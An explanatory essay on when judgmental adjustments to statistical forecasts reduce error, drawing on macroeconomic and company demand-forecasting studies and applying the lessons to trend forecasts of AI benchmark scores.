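# Judgmental adjustment of statistical forecasts and its lessons for predicting AI benchmark scores

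## What a baseline forecast is and when changing it reduces error

Judgmental adjustment is the practice of changing a statistical model's forecast by hand. Suppose a manufacturer's software uses several years of sales to forecast that customers will buy 100 units of a product next month. A planner knows that a supermarket chain will promote the product that month and raises the forecast to 130. Customers buy 120. If the company kept both forecasts, it can see that the planner's change reduced the error from 20 units to 10.

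Companies have long used judgment to adjust the statistical forecasts they plan with, and economic institutions do much the same with the output of their macroeconomic models. Researchers have used records of these forecasts to find out when the adjustments reduce error. The same question applies to forecasts of AI benchmark scores, which people have been making since 2021, often with access to past scores and sometimes with a fitted trend. Forecasters can extend the trend unchanged or adjust it because they think they have relevant knowledge.

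The *baseline forecast* is the number that a statistical method produces from past data alone, before anyone adjusts it. The size of an adjustment is the final forecast minus the baseline, or +30 units for the planner above. Economists measure judgment the same way, and *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions* (2024) defines it as a forecaster's deviation from a baseline. Outsiders often cannot see the baseline. The paper cites McNees in 1990 and Clements in 1995, who could evaluate what judgment had contributed to American and British forecasts because they had gained access to unpublished material.

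A person who changes a baseline needs *extra information*, meaning knowledge that is relevant to the outcome and not already in the baseline's data or method. The promotion qualifies if the software has no record of it. If the software already allows for promotions, the planner who adds 30 units counts the promotion twice. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) describe this failure, among others, in *Forecasting*, a review of the field that also covers the reasons practitioners give for adjusting. Some want to allow for an exceptional event or for confidential information that the model lacks, and adjustments of this kind could improve a forecast. Others want to keep control of the process or to feel responsible for the number, and Petropoulos and colleagues expect changes made for those reasons to do harm.

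### Keeping score

In *FVA*, Gilliland (2013) describes a company storing the statistical forecast, the final forecast and the actual value for every product in every period, so 100 products over 52 weeks make 5,200 rows. The analyst adds a *no-change forecast*, which repeats the latest actual value and takes almost no effort to make. *Forecast value added* is the reduction in error from each step in the forecasting process.

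In Gilliland's illustrative table, the no-change forecast is off by 50% on average, the statistical forecast by 40% and the managers' final forecast by 42%. The model reduced the error by ten points, and the managers' changes increased it by two. Someone who compared only the first and last numbers would see an eight-point improvement and might credit the managers for it. The pattern was similar in a real case at Newell Rubbermaid, the consumer goods company, where the statistical forecast improved on no-change by five points and the managers' overrides lost two of them. The company's analysts also plotted the results by product and found that the statistical forecast had done considerably worse than no-change for many products. A baseline that is good on average can still be poor in many individual cases, and a person might be able to improve the forecast in those cases.

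The choice of error measure matters more than it seems. Absolute error is the size of the miss, ignoring its direction. Squared error multiplies the miss by itself, so one miss of 20 counts as much as four misses of 10. Percentage error, the usual measure in business, divides the miss by the outcome. Benchmark scores are already percentages, so absolute and percentage error are easy to confuse. If the forecast is 10% and the score turns out to be 20%, the absolute error is 10 percentage points and the percentage error is 50%.

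These measures reward different forecasts. As Petropoulos and colleagues explain, the mean of a forecaster's beliefs minimises expected squared error, while the median minimises expected absolute error. If a forecaster gives a benchmark score a three-in-four chance of staying at 20% and a one-in-four chance of jumping to 80%, the median is 20% and the mean is 35%. Each is a sensible forecast under its own measure, so announcing the measure only after the forecast is made is unfair.

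### The condition for an adjustment to help

Let *e* be the baseline's error, meaning the outcome minus the baseline, and let *a* be the adjustment. The final forecast's error is then *e* − *a*. The change helps if |*e* − *a*| is smaller than |*e*|, and squaring both sides turns this into

a² < 2ae.

The adjustment reduces error only if *a* has the same sign as *e* and |*a*| is smaller than 2|*e*|. It must go in the right direction and overshoot by less than the baseline missed. The planner's baseline was 20 units too low, so any increase of less than 40 would have helped. The increase of 30 did help, but an increase of 50 would have turned a miss of 20 into a miss of 30, even though the planner was right about the promotion.

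When the adjustment *a* is tiny, whether it helps depends almost entirely on its direction, because the size condition fails only if the baseline is nearly perfect. If the typical miss is 20 units, a planner who changes forecasts by one unit will improve them nearly every time the change is in the right direction. So if a company's small adjustments usually made forecasts worse, its planners must often have adjusted in the wrong direction. This helps in interpreting a finding that Petropoulos and colleagues report from supply-chain companies, where large adjustments improved accuracy more than small ones.

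Nobody gets every adjustment right, so the practical question concerns averages. Write E[·] for the average over many forecasts. The average squared error after adjustment is

E[(e − a)²] = E[e²] − 2E[ae] + E[a²].

It is lower than E[*e*²], the baseline's own average squared error, only if 2E[*ae*] > E[*a*²]. Dividing through by E[*a*²] gives a single number to watch,

k = E[ae] / E[a²],

and the adjustments reduce squared error only if *k* exceeds one half.

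The number *k* measures how much of the adjustment turned out to be needed. If *k* is 1, the adjustments were about the right size. When a planner moved forecasts by 10 units, the outcomes were on average 10 units from the baselines in the same direction. If *k* is 0.3, the outcomes were only 3 units from the baselines. A *k* above 1 means the adjustments were too small, and a negative *k* means they mostly went in the wrong direction, with larger adjustments counting more.

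Four adjustments make this concrete. A planner raises three forecasts by 10 units and lowers one by 10. The three raised baselines turn out to have been 12 too low, 2 too high and 6 too low, and the lowered one 4 too high. So the planner had the direction right three times out of four. But the average movement justified was (12 − 2 + 6 + 4)/4 = 5 units against the 10 made, which puts *k* at exactly one half. The squared errors sum to 200 before the adjustments and to 200 after them. All that good direction-finding bought nothing, because the planner moved too far. (Halving every adjustment would have helped, since the break-even value of *k* then drops to a quarter.)

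By the same algebra, adjustment lowers average squared error by (2*k* − 1)E[*a*²], or raises it if that quantity is negative. If the adjustments are unrelated to the baseline's errors, *k* is zero and average squared error rises by E[*a*²]. Suppose a baseline misses by 4 and a person moves it by 2, up or down on a coin toss. The final miss is either 2 or 6. The average absolute error is still 4, but the average squared error rises from 16 to 20, an increase equal to the square of the adjustment.

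A forecaster can get a good *k* in two ways, because E[*ae*] equals the covariance of *a* and *e* plus the product of their averages. The covariance is large when the forecaster can tell which baselines will be too low and which too high, which usually takes extra information about the individual case. The product of averages is large when the baseline is consistently biased in one direction and the forecaster adjusts to offset the bias. A forecaster who knows nothing about any single product, but has noticed that the software's forecasts are always too low, can still reduce error by raising all of them.

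*k* is the slope of a regression, without a constant, of the baseline's errors on the adjustments. It is closely related to tests of what Petropoulos and colleagues call forecast encompassing, which check whether one forecast already contains all the useful information in another. If *k* is zero, no rescaling of the adjustments would have improved on the baseline. An estimate of *k* from a handful of forecasts is very noisy, and Gilliland gives the same warning about tables of value added, where some of the differences are due to chance.

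### What a benchmark is and how a trend goes through it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes the score as a function of the benchmark's version, the prompt or software around the model, the computing budget at the time of the test and the judge that marks the answers. Changing any of these can change the score even if the model stays the same. A forecast of a benchmark score therefore has to specify these details, or the forecaster and scorer may be referring to different quantities.

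To fit a trend, an analyst first discards most of the scores, because developers release small, cheap models all the time, and their scores are little help in predicting how good the best model will be next year. When release date is the input, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) follows a typical rule and keeps a score only if no earlier model had beaten it. This leaves a short, rising series. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did something similar with five well-known tests and had between seven and ten points per benchmark.

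*Trend extrapolation* means fitting a line or curve to past scores and extending it. A straight line is the simplest choice, but a rising one eventually passes 100%, which no score can do. The usual remedy is the *log-odds scale*, which replaces a score *p* (as a fraction) with ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A score of 50% becomes 0, 5% becomes −2.94 and 95% becomes +2.94. An S-shaped rise that starts slowly, speeds up through the middle and flattens near the top becomes a straight line on this scale. The analyst converts the scores, fits the line, extends it and converts the result back to a percentage.

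*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason, beyond the shape of the plot, to expect benchmark scores to follow an S-curve over time. It places each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale, and assumes that the log-odds of a score equal capability minus difficulty, multiplied by a constant for that benchmark. In a fit to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, the capability of the leading models rose roughly in a straight line over time, although the fit did not use dates. If capability rises steadily, so do the log-odds of the score on any one benchmark, and the score itself follows an S-curve. The paper acknowledges that this is a simplification, because one number cannot capture everything a model is good or bad at.

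Few benchmarks really run from 0 to 100. Random guessing earns 25% on a test with four options per question, and wrong answers in the answer key hold even a perfect model below 100%. *Forecasting within limits* (2014) gives the general formula. With a floor *L* and a ceiling *U*, the analyst converts each score *x* to

y = ln((x − L)/(U − x)),

fits the trend to *y*, and converts back with *x* = *L* + (*U* − *L*)·exp(*y*)/(1 + exp(*y*)). The conversion keeps values in order but stretches the distances between them, so quantiles survive it and averages do not. If the uncertainty around the line is symmetric on the log-odds scale, the converted forecast is a median. Such a baseline suits absolute error better than squared error.

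*Saturation* is the stage at which scores are near a benchmark's ceiling and can rise little further. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test, which also requires the best models' scores to be too close together to distinguish statistically. If the top scores are close together but still far from the ceiling, they call this stagnation, and a new type of model may raise the scores again. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they examined were saturated. Saturation limits how far a baseline forecast can fall below the true score. If the baseline is 96%, raising it can reduce the error by at most four points, while lowering it to 86% reduces the error only if the true score is below 91%.

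### One rise, several baselines

If the best score on a benchmark rose from 5% to 15% in a year, a straight-line forecast adds ten percentage points a year, giving 25% after one more year and 35% after two.

The log-odds forecast is easiest to calculate in plain odds. A score of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053, and 15% means odds of 15 to 85, or 0.176, so the odds grew by a factor of 3.35 in a year. Another year at that rate takes them to 0.59, a score of about 37%, and one more year takes them to 1.98, or about 66%. A forecaster who instead extends the scores in a straight line, adding 10 points a year, predicts 35%. The two forecasts differ by 31 points after two years, even though both use only the same two scores.

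Other choices are open to them as well:

| How the forecaster extends the rise from 5% to 15% | One year on | Two years on |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 15% | 15% |
| Straight line | 25% | 35% |
| Log-odds, floor 0%, ceiling 100% | 37% | 66% |
| Log-odds, ceiling 90% | 36% | 63% |
| Log-odds, floor 3% | 50% | 87% |
| Log-odds, with one more data point: 4% a year before the 5% | 24% | 39% |
| Constant growth factor (the score triples each year) | 45% | 135% |

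The last row gives an absurd forecast by the second year, which helps somewhat in ruling it out. A careful forecaster might make any of the other choices. Lowering the ceiling by ten points hardly changes the forecast this early. Raising the floor by three points raises the forecast a great deal, because a score of 5% is then only two points above guessing and the rise to 15% looks much steeper. Adding an earlier year of slow progress to the fit lowers the log-odds forecast to within a few points of the straight line's, slightly below it after one year and slightly above it after two.

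Choosing a curve is not much easier with real series. Krakauer fitted a straight line and two kinds of S-curve to the best scores on each of the five benchmarks, and compared them by a standard criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, a symmetric S-curve did best but nearly tied with the straight line, at 25.9 to 27.0 (lower is better). On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the straight line was clearly best. On the programming test HumanEval, an asymmetric S-curve did best, but its fitted ceiling was an impossible 104%.

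Part of the difficulty is that the start of an S-curve looks like exponential growth. The evaluation group METR measures AI progress by *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. This measure has no ceiling. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) fitted an exponential to 12 frontier models and argued that, without any sign of levelling off, one could not predict whether or when a plateau would come. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to a later version of the same data, which put the turning point in June 2025, eight months before they published. They used the fit to argue that the data alone could not rule out either curve, not to make a forecast. Their argument seems right about the choice of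 curve.

The choice of data window can matter as much. Ho and colleagues found that their capability trend broke in April 2024, after which the leading models improved almost twice as fast. A forecaster who extended the trend from September 2024 would have forecast slightly too little progress over the next year, because "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived just then. Ho and colleagues chose that date as the worst case, but a forecaster at the time could not have known this from the fitted line.

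In their review, Petropoulos and colleagues warn that S-curve fitting programs tend to set the ceiling too low, especially with noisy data, because they flatten the curve as early and as low as the data permit. They advise trying several fits with different weights on the data points and favouring the highest ceiling, if there is good justification for it. They also cite the view that forecasters should not trust a ceiling estimated before the curve's midpoint, and a benchmark at 15% is well short of that. Akhtar and colleagues found reliable estimates of benchmark ceilings so rare that they used the best score so far instead. That is reasonable for judging whether a benchmark is saturated today, but useless for forecasting a rise.

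When a benchmark is replaced, an analyst who wants to join the old and new scores into one long trend has to choose a scale again. Costa took six systems with scores on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, and fitted a line from old scores to new. On the log-odds scale the slope was 0.98, so the new test looked like the old one shifted by a constant. The slope was 1.31 on raw percentages and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale. The uncertainty is wide because the fit uses only six systems.

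A trend baseline for a benchmark already reflects somebody's judgment, which makes it harder to tell whether an adjustment helped. In the earlier example of a benchmark at 15%, say a forecaster predicts 30% for the following year and the best score turns out to be 40%. The forecast is 5 points above the straight-line baseline of 25%. That adjustment is in the right direction but 10 points too small, and it cuts the error from 15 points to 10. The same forecast is 7 points below the log-odds baseline of 37%, which needed to go up by 3, so measured from there the adjustment raises the error from 3 points to 10. If the forecaster never saw either baseline, there was no adjustment. We can still compare the forecast with a line fitted afterwards, but the gap only shows how the forecaster did against a trend, not how people treat a baseline they have seen.

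## Economists who adjusted their macroeconomic models

A large macroeconomic model is a system of equations, each predicting one part of the economy, such as consumer spending or wages, from other parts. Solving the equations together gives a baseline forecast, but forecasters rarely publish it without adjusting it.

Economists usually adjust a macroeconomic model's forecast with an *add-factor*, a number added to the constant term of an equation. Suppose a model predicts growth in consumer spending as 0.5 plus 0.6 times growth in income. If income grows by 2.5%, the equation gives 2.0%. But in each of the last three quarters, spending grew about 0.4 points faster than the equation predicted, so the forecaster adds 0.4. The government has also announced a tax rebate that the model can't represent, so the forecaster adds another 0.3, bringing the forecast to 2.7%. Other equations use consumer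 spending as an input, so when the forecaster solves the model again, the forecasts for imports and employment change too. Forecasters can also override a result outright, for instance after the statistics office has revised the figures that the equation starts from.

Elbourne, Kranendonk and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating CPB's published GDP growth forecasts*, describe how CPB, the Dutch government's economic planning bureau, made its forecasts. Its model had about 2,600 equations, of which only 50 described how households and firms behave. The rest were mostly accounting identities and rules of thumb. Around 200 of the model's inputs existed only so that staff could adjust the forecasts. After a first run, CPB's specialists compared the results with what they knew from other sources, often smaller models of their own for subjects such as pensions. The forecasting team put the specialists'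 suggestions into the equations and reran the model, usually for three rounds in all.

Elbourne and colleagues cite a respectable argument for such adjustments from the econometricians Hendry and Clements, who hold that economies sometimes shift suddenly, leaving an equation's forecasts too high or too low by a roughly constant amount. Changing the equation's constant then corrects the forecast, even if nobody yet understands the shift.

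### Four American forecasters

For *Man vs. Model?* (1990), Stephen McNees, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, obtained the baseline and published forecasts of four prominent American forecasters. The records covered about three years and 21 variables, from interest rates to business inventories. Not every forecaster predicted every variable, so the records contained 71 forecaster-variable pairs, each with 11 to 13 forecasts at the shortest horizon.

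Adjustment improved 62% of the 841 forecasts made one quarter ahead. The best of the four forecasters improved 68% and the worst 55%, which is not clearly better than chance. Adjustment could slightly improve most forecasts but make a few much worse, so McNees also compared root mean squared errors (the square root of the average squared error, in the same units as the forecast). Adjustment lowered this error in 54 of the 71 pairs at one quarter ahead, 48 at four quarters, and 45 at eight. The longer forecasts covered overlapping periods, however, so they provide very little independent evidence.

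McNees then checked whether the adjustments were the right size. One quarter ahead, 46% went in the right direction but not far enough, 17% went too far but still helped, 11% went so far that they did harm, and 26% went in the wrong direction. McNees classed the last three groups, 54% of the adjustments, as "too aggressive". That is not as bad as it sounds, because half of a forecaster's adjustments would count as too aggressive even if they were exactly right on average and the remaining surprises were equally likely to go either way.

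A regression gives better evidence of overadjustment. For each pair, McNees calculated the weight on the adjustments that would have minimised squared error, which is the *k* of the previous section. Most of the weights were below 1. Among those that differed from 1 by a lenient statistical test, 32 were below 1 and 13 above at one quarter ahead, and the balance was similar at longer horizons. But adjustment lowered the squared error in three quarters of the pairs, so *k* was usually above one half. The economists' adjustments usually improved the forecast but tended to be too large, so most of the economists would have done better to shrink their adjustments than to publish either the baseline or the forecast they chose.

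### Newer data and other extra information

The results by variable suggest that much of the forecasters' useful knowledge came from recent data that the models lacked. Adjustment improved 90% of the one-quarter forecasts of short-term interest rates. The models ran on quarterly data, but a forecaster working partway through a quarter could already look up some of that quarter's rates. Adjustment also did well on long-term interest rates (78%) and consumer prices (76%), for which new figures come out at least monthly. It did badly on business inventories (46%) and worst on imports (36%), for which forecasters had hardly any reliable current figures. They adjusted their import forecasts anyway, and McNees found those changes excessive at least 69% of the time.

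The pattern has exceptions. Adjustment improved 74% of the profit forecasts, even though profit figures arrive late. The money supply figures came out weekly, but adjustment improved only 56% of the money supply forecasts.

The gain from adjustment generally shrank at longer horizons, as it should if it came mainly from newer data. Adjusted forecasts had the lower average error for 18 of the 21 variables at one quarter ahead, 14 at four quarters and 11 at eight. *The State of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, a review of American and British forecasting, reports that published forecasts also become less accurate at longer horizons. In a long-running survey of American forecasters, the typical error in forecasts of output growth was 2.4 percentage points (at an annual rate) for the current quarter and 3.0 for the next one. Accuracy improved substantially as soon as the first month's data for the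 quarter came in.

But two of McNees's four forecasters accounted for the whole decline. The other two improved their long-range forecasts at least as often as their short-range ones, which early data releases can't explain. For one broad measure of prices, adjustment improved 59% of forecasts one quarter ahead and 85% of forecasts eight quarters ahead. McNees took this as a sign that forecasters could tell when a model's long-run price forecast was going wrong. The evidence is weak at most, because there were only four to six forecasts per forecaster at eight quarters ahead.

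For an AI benchmark, the nearest equivalent to newer data is a score a developer publishes after the last one in the fitted trend. A forecaster who has seen that score has good reason to change the baseline for next month, but less reason to change the one for two years from now by the same amount.

### Bias and persistence at the Dutch planning bureau

CPB's record is longer than the one McNees had. *One model and various experts* (Franses, Kranendonk and Lanser, 2011) compares CPB's published forecasts from 1997 to 2008 with a re-creation of what its model would have forecast without expert changes. The published forecasts were far more accurate, particularly at short horizons.

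Part of the gain came from removing bias. The model's forecasts were consistently too high or consistently too low for a range of variables, while the published forecasts were more often unbiased. The experts raised forecasts more often than they lowered them, and the size of their adjustments depended on the model's forecast. However, one adjustment did not help predict the next.

The gain from adjustment varied widely between variables. Elbourne and colleagues, citing an earlier analysis by Franses and others, reported that adjustment had only a small effect on accuracy except for some prices. The model and the published forecast were almost equally accurate for growth in gross domestic product (GDP). Kranendonk and Franses (2007), in *On the optimality of expert-adjusted forecasts*, examined ten CPB variables and found that expertise brought almost all the forecasts closer to the outcomes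 but made little difference to their results on a statistical test of optimality.

McNees's results for output look much the same. Adjustment improved only 55% of the one-quarter forecasts of real gross national product (GNP), the measure of output that American forecasters then used, and 50% of those for four and eight quarters ahead. Output growth, the headline number, depends on nearly everything else in the model, so knowing this month's interest rate helps far less in forecasting it.

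### Studies that could not see the baseline

Researchers have also tried to measure judgment without access to the baseline. *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions* uses thousands of predictions that economists gave to the financial data company Bloomberg between 2000 and 2022. Each was an estimate of American growth in a quarter that had already ended, made before the official figure came out. The study uses the median prediction as every economist's baseline. Only 19% of the economists who contributed regularly predicted the first official estimate of growth more accurately than the median did. For the two later revisions, the shares were 7% and 26%.

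The paper concludes, in contrast to McNees, that judgment generally did not improve accuracy, but this does not follow from its result. The median forecast already includes the judgment of dozens of economists, and because their individual errors partly cancel, it would probably be more accurate than most of their forecasts even if every economist had improved on a private model. The result is good evidence for combining forecasts, but it doesn't show whether these economists should have adjusted their models.

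The study also finds that judgment persists. An economist who was one point above the median in one quarter tended to be about 0.1 points above it in the next, even after the analysis allowed for each person's usual position. The paper offers anchoring, or staying too close to a number already in mind, as one explanation. But an economist whose model runs high for a few quarters would produce the same pattern without any judgment. The effect is also small, explaining less than 2% of the variation in the simplest version of the regression. The CPB study, which had data on the actual adjustments, found no such persistence.

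Franses and de Bruijn (2016), in *Benchmarking Judgmentally Adjusted Forecasts*, tried two substitutes for a missing baseline. One was the no-change forecast, and the other was an estimate of the best forecast a model could have made, calculated from the published forecasts and the outcomes. They applied both to the International Monetary Fund's forecasts of American growth and to forecasts of a quarterly Dutch indicator. The published forecast was the most accurate of the three in 27% of the American years and 21% of the Dutch quarters. The estimated model forecast is a harsh standard because it uses the outcomes, which no forecaster could have known at the time.

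Franses and de Bruijn noticed that the experts' successes tended to come early in recoveries from recession, when a model fitted to past data might well need adjusting. Five of the six successful American years came early in a recovery, but only four of the nine Dutch quarters did.

### Was the baseline too weak?

Even where researchers have the true baseline, one can object that it was never meant to be used without adjustment. According to Elbourne and colleagues, CPB's economists would never consider publishing their model's raw forecast. A team that knows it will correct the model by hand has little reason to make the raw forecast accurate, so beating that forecast is weak evidence that judgment adds accuracy.

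McNees's data partly answer this. The four baselines already included a fixed rule for carrying recent misses forward. In the spending example, such a rule could have supplied the 0.4 points for the equation's recent run of misses, and the forecaster would get credit only for the 0.3 points for the tax rebate. The gains that McNees measured were therefore gains over a baseline that had already received the most obvious correction. (An analyst can do something similar for a benchmark by shifting the fitted curve so that it passes through the latest score.)

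McNees also compared a different group of four adjusted forecasts with three models whose owners did not adjust the results. Charles Nelson's benchmark model predicted each variable from its own past values. Robert Litterman's *vector autoregression* predicted several variables from the recent values of all of them, with almost no economic theory. Ray Fair's model included economic theory, and Fair chose assumptions about matters such as government spending but did not adjust the results. The table gives the adjusted forecasts' error as a percentage of each model's error, averaged over horizons, so a figure below 100 means the adjusted forecasts were more accurate.

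| Unadjusted model | Period | All variables | Real GNP | Inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson | 1976–89 | 86 | 84 | 92 | not compared |
| Litterman | 1980–89 | 87 | 101 | 55 | 113 |
| Fair | 1983–89 | 84 | 116 | 89 | 79 |

Overall, the adjusted forecasts had errors about 15% smaller than those of models designed to be used without adjustment. On output, though, they did no better than Litterman's model and worse than Fair's. These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of adjustment, because the adjusted forecasts started from different models, which may have been better to begin with. A forecaster in 1985 could not have known which rival model would be most accurate in the following years. Litterman's model had the most accurate forecasts of business investment in the early 1980s and the least accurate in the late 1980s.

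Elbourne and colleagues ran a tougher test on Dutch growth. They built hundreds of small vector autoregressions, using only the data available at the time of each CPB forecast. Most single models did worse than CPB, but averages over many models often matched or beat it. The clearest differences are in the forecasts for the current year, which CPB published in March and again in September, when it had growth figures for the first two quarters. These are the average misses for 2001 to 2006, in percentage points:

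| Forecast of the current year's growth | Made in March | Made in September |
|---|---|---|
| Average of models using yearly data | 1.40 | 1.53 |
| CPB's published forecast | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Average of models using quarterly data | 0.89 | 0.35 |

CPB's forecasts were much more accurate than those of the yearly models, which could not use the two new quarters of data, but less accurate than those of the quarterly models, which could. Six years is a very short record, and CPB and the quarterly models were about equally accurate in their September forecasts of the following year's growth. Still, the objection seems right that some of the apparent value of judgment comes from recent data, and that a statistical method with the same data can capture it too.

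Franses (2014), in *Evaluating CPB's Forecasts*, compared CPB's published forecasts for 1971 to 2007 with those from simple equations that predict each variable from its own past. CPB was significantly more accurate for seven of ten variables, which suggests that its experts did more than repair a bad model. But for four of the ten, combining CPB's forecast with the simple one gave a significantly better forecast than CPB's alone, so the experts had left some useful information in the past data unused. Franses suggested that CPB might do better to adjust the simple forecasts instead. A simple baseline also makes it much easier to see which information is already in the forecast, and so to avoid counting it twice.

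## Adjusted demand forecasts in four companies, and later checks

McNees had 841 one-quarter forecasts. A manufacturer with a few hundred products makes that many sales forecasts in a few months. Researchers can therefore use company records to study finer questions, such as whether large adjustments improve accuracy more than small ones and whether raising a forecast helps as much as lowering it.

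Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies for *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. In three of the four, the planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and were more often in the wrong direction.

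The result about size has since become a rule of thumb. *Judgmental adjustments*, an OTexts textbook chapter, recommends adjusting only with important extra information, and concludes from this that adjustments seem most accurate when they are large. Later studies support only parts of the rule.

### How the companies made and recorded their forecasts

The working paper *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) gave detailed results from the same companies. Three were manufacturers that forecast monthly. The fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly and supplied data on two groups of products.

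| Company | Forecasts | Products | Share adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 5,165 | 213 | 63% |
| Food | 2,360 | 296 | 92% |
| Household products | 2,803 | 244 | 61% |
| Retailer, first group | 12,400 | 191 | 14% |
| Retailer, second group | 43,340 | 592 | 8% |

At the start of each period, the company's software produced a baseline from past sales, usually with exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives recent ones more weight. Staff from forecasting, marketing, sales and production then met to review it. They looked at promotion plans, weather forecasts, stock levels and recent errors, and agreed a final forecast. The researchers recorded both forecasts, for one period ahead only, and the actual sales. They left out products with sales or baselines below ten units. They also observed the process and interviewed the forecasters, who all said that accuracy was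 a goal.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, counted 17 forecasting meetings a month at the pharmaceutical company, which took about 80 hours of managers' time. The retailer's four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week, which probably explains why they did not adjust most of them. Fildes and Goodwin put the average share of adjusted forecasts at 75%, but that figure can only describe the manufacturers. Across all 66,068 forecasts the share was 19%, because most of them came from the retailer.

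When planners adjusted a forecast, they often changed it substantially. The manufacturers' median upward adjustment was 20% of the baseline, and their median downward adjustment was 14%. The retailer's medians were 33% upward and 27% downward.

### Accuracy by company and direction

The researchers mainly used the average percentage error, ignoring direction, after discarding the most extreme 2% of cases. They also reported the median, which a few huge misses can't distort. The table gives both for the forecasts that planners changed.

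| Forecasts | Mean error, baseline | Mean error, final | Median error, baseline | Median error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Lowering a forecast reduced both the median and the mean error, for the retailer and the manufacturers alike. Raising a forecast more than doubled the retailer's error. For the manufacturers, upward adjustments reduced the median error but increased the mean, so most of the harm came from a minority of very large errors.

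Fildes and Goodwin report that adjustments lowered the manufacturers' mean error by 3.6 percentage points overall, the average of a 20-point gain from downward adjustments and a 10-point loss from upward ones. They say that banning upward adjustments would have raised the improvement to over 20 points, but that figure seems to cover only the forecasts that planners lowered. Averaged over all the adjusted forecasts, as the 3.6 points are, the gain from a ban would have been about 9 points. A ban would also have removed the small improvement in median error that the manufacturers' upward adjustments brought.

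Fildes and Goodwin found that the retailer's forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, so their results look terrible when judged as sales forecasts. If the software forecast sales of 500 units, a forecaster might enter 550 to avoid running out. That may be a sensible amount to order, but it is a bad forecast of sales, and nobody at the company had clearly defined which one the number was meant to be.

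The retailer also had a poor baseline. On the products whose forecasts the retailer lowered, the baseline had a mean error of 40.9%. Adjustment reduced this to 28.5%, but repeating last week's sales gave an error of only 24.5%. Among the manufacturers, the food company had a similar problem with its baseline. Fildes and colleagues note that none of the four companies had tuned its forecasting method to get the best out of the software.

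Bias varied between the manufacturers too. Fildes and colleagues measured how much of the variation in forecast errors could be explained by the final forecasts themselves. If planners had used their information properly, the forecasts would have explained none of it. After upward adjustments, they explained 2.5% at the pharmaceutical company, 6.7% at the food company and 16.5% at the household products company. At the retailer, they explained 30% for one product group and 45% for the other. Pooling the manufacturers' results hides the fact that planners at the pharmaceutical company had almost no bias of this sort.

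### Wrong directions and overshooting

To compare large adjustments with small ones, the working paper split each company's upward adjustments at their median size, and did the same for its downward adjustments. It then counted how often the planner had moved the forecast towards actual sales.

| Adjustment | Manufacturers, right direction | Retailer, right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Small, upward | 55% | 36% |
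| Large, upward | 74% | 61% |
| Small, downward | 63% | 77% |
| Large, downward | 79% | 82% |

Large adjustments went in the right direction more often than small ones in every case. The manufacturers' small upward adjustments went in the right direction little more than half the time, and the retailer's did so less often.

About a third of the manufacturers' upward adjustments moved the forecast in the right direction but not far enough, a third overshot the actual figure, and a third went in the wrong direction. Upward adjustments in the wrong direction increased error by far the most, adding 44 points to the percentage error on average, while downward adjustments in the wrong direction added 11.

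Fildes and colleagues concluded that the planners were too optimistic about sales. If the planners had instead been right about a promotion but expected its effect a month too early, one wrong-way adjustment should seldom follow another. But in the period after a wrong-way adjustment in either direction, 43% of the manufacturers' upward adjustments also went the wrong way.

When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast, the median baseline had been 9.8% too low, so they had generally picked the right products. But they raised the forecasts too far, and the median final forecast was 9.4% too high. When they lowered a forecast, the median error went from 14.0% too high to 2.2% too low, which was a large improvement. At the retailer, the baselines that forecasters raised had a median error of zero, and the median final forecast was 39% too high.

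Fildes and colleagues also estimated what fraction of each adjustment was needed. This figure is close to *k*, which must exceed one half for adjustments to lower squared error. For the manufacturers it was 0.99 for downward adjustments and 0.45 for upward ones, and for the retailer it was 0.62 and 0.27. The manufacturers' downward adjustments were therefore almost exactly the right size, but less than half of each upward adjustment was justified. McNees's economists also tended to adjust too far, but usually by less than the manufacturers' planners did when adjusting upward.

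### A test of the rule about small adjustments

If small adjustments make forecasts worse, forbidding them should help. The working paper tested this on roughly the most recent fifth of the data by removing the smallest half of the planners' adjustments and using the baseline forecasts instead.

Banning small adjustments generally did not reduce the mean error. For the manufacturers, it rose from 42.5% to 45.1% on forecasts that planners had raised, and from 29.8% to 36.0% on those they had lowered. For the retailer, it hardly changed on raised forecasts (47.7% to 47.3%) and rose from 23.6% to 27.0% on lowered ones. The median errors were somewhat more favorable to the ban, particularly for the retailer's raised forecasts, where the median fell from 41.8% to 35.6%. But Fildes and colleagues concluded that preventing small adjustments was unlikely to improve accuracy for either raised or lowered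 forecasts.

Part of the reason is that many small downward adjustments were in the right direction but too small, and they helped most when the baseline was badly wrong. If the baseline is ten times actual sales, lowering it by 5% reduces the percentage error by 50 points. The harmful upward adjustments were large, so a ban on small adjustments did not prevent them.

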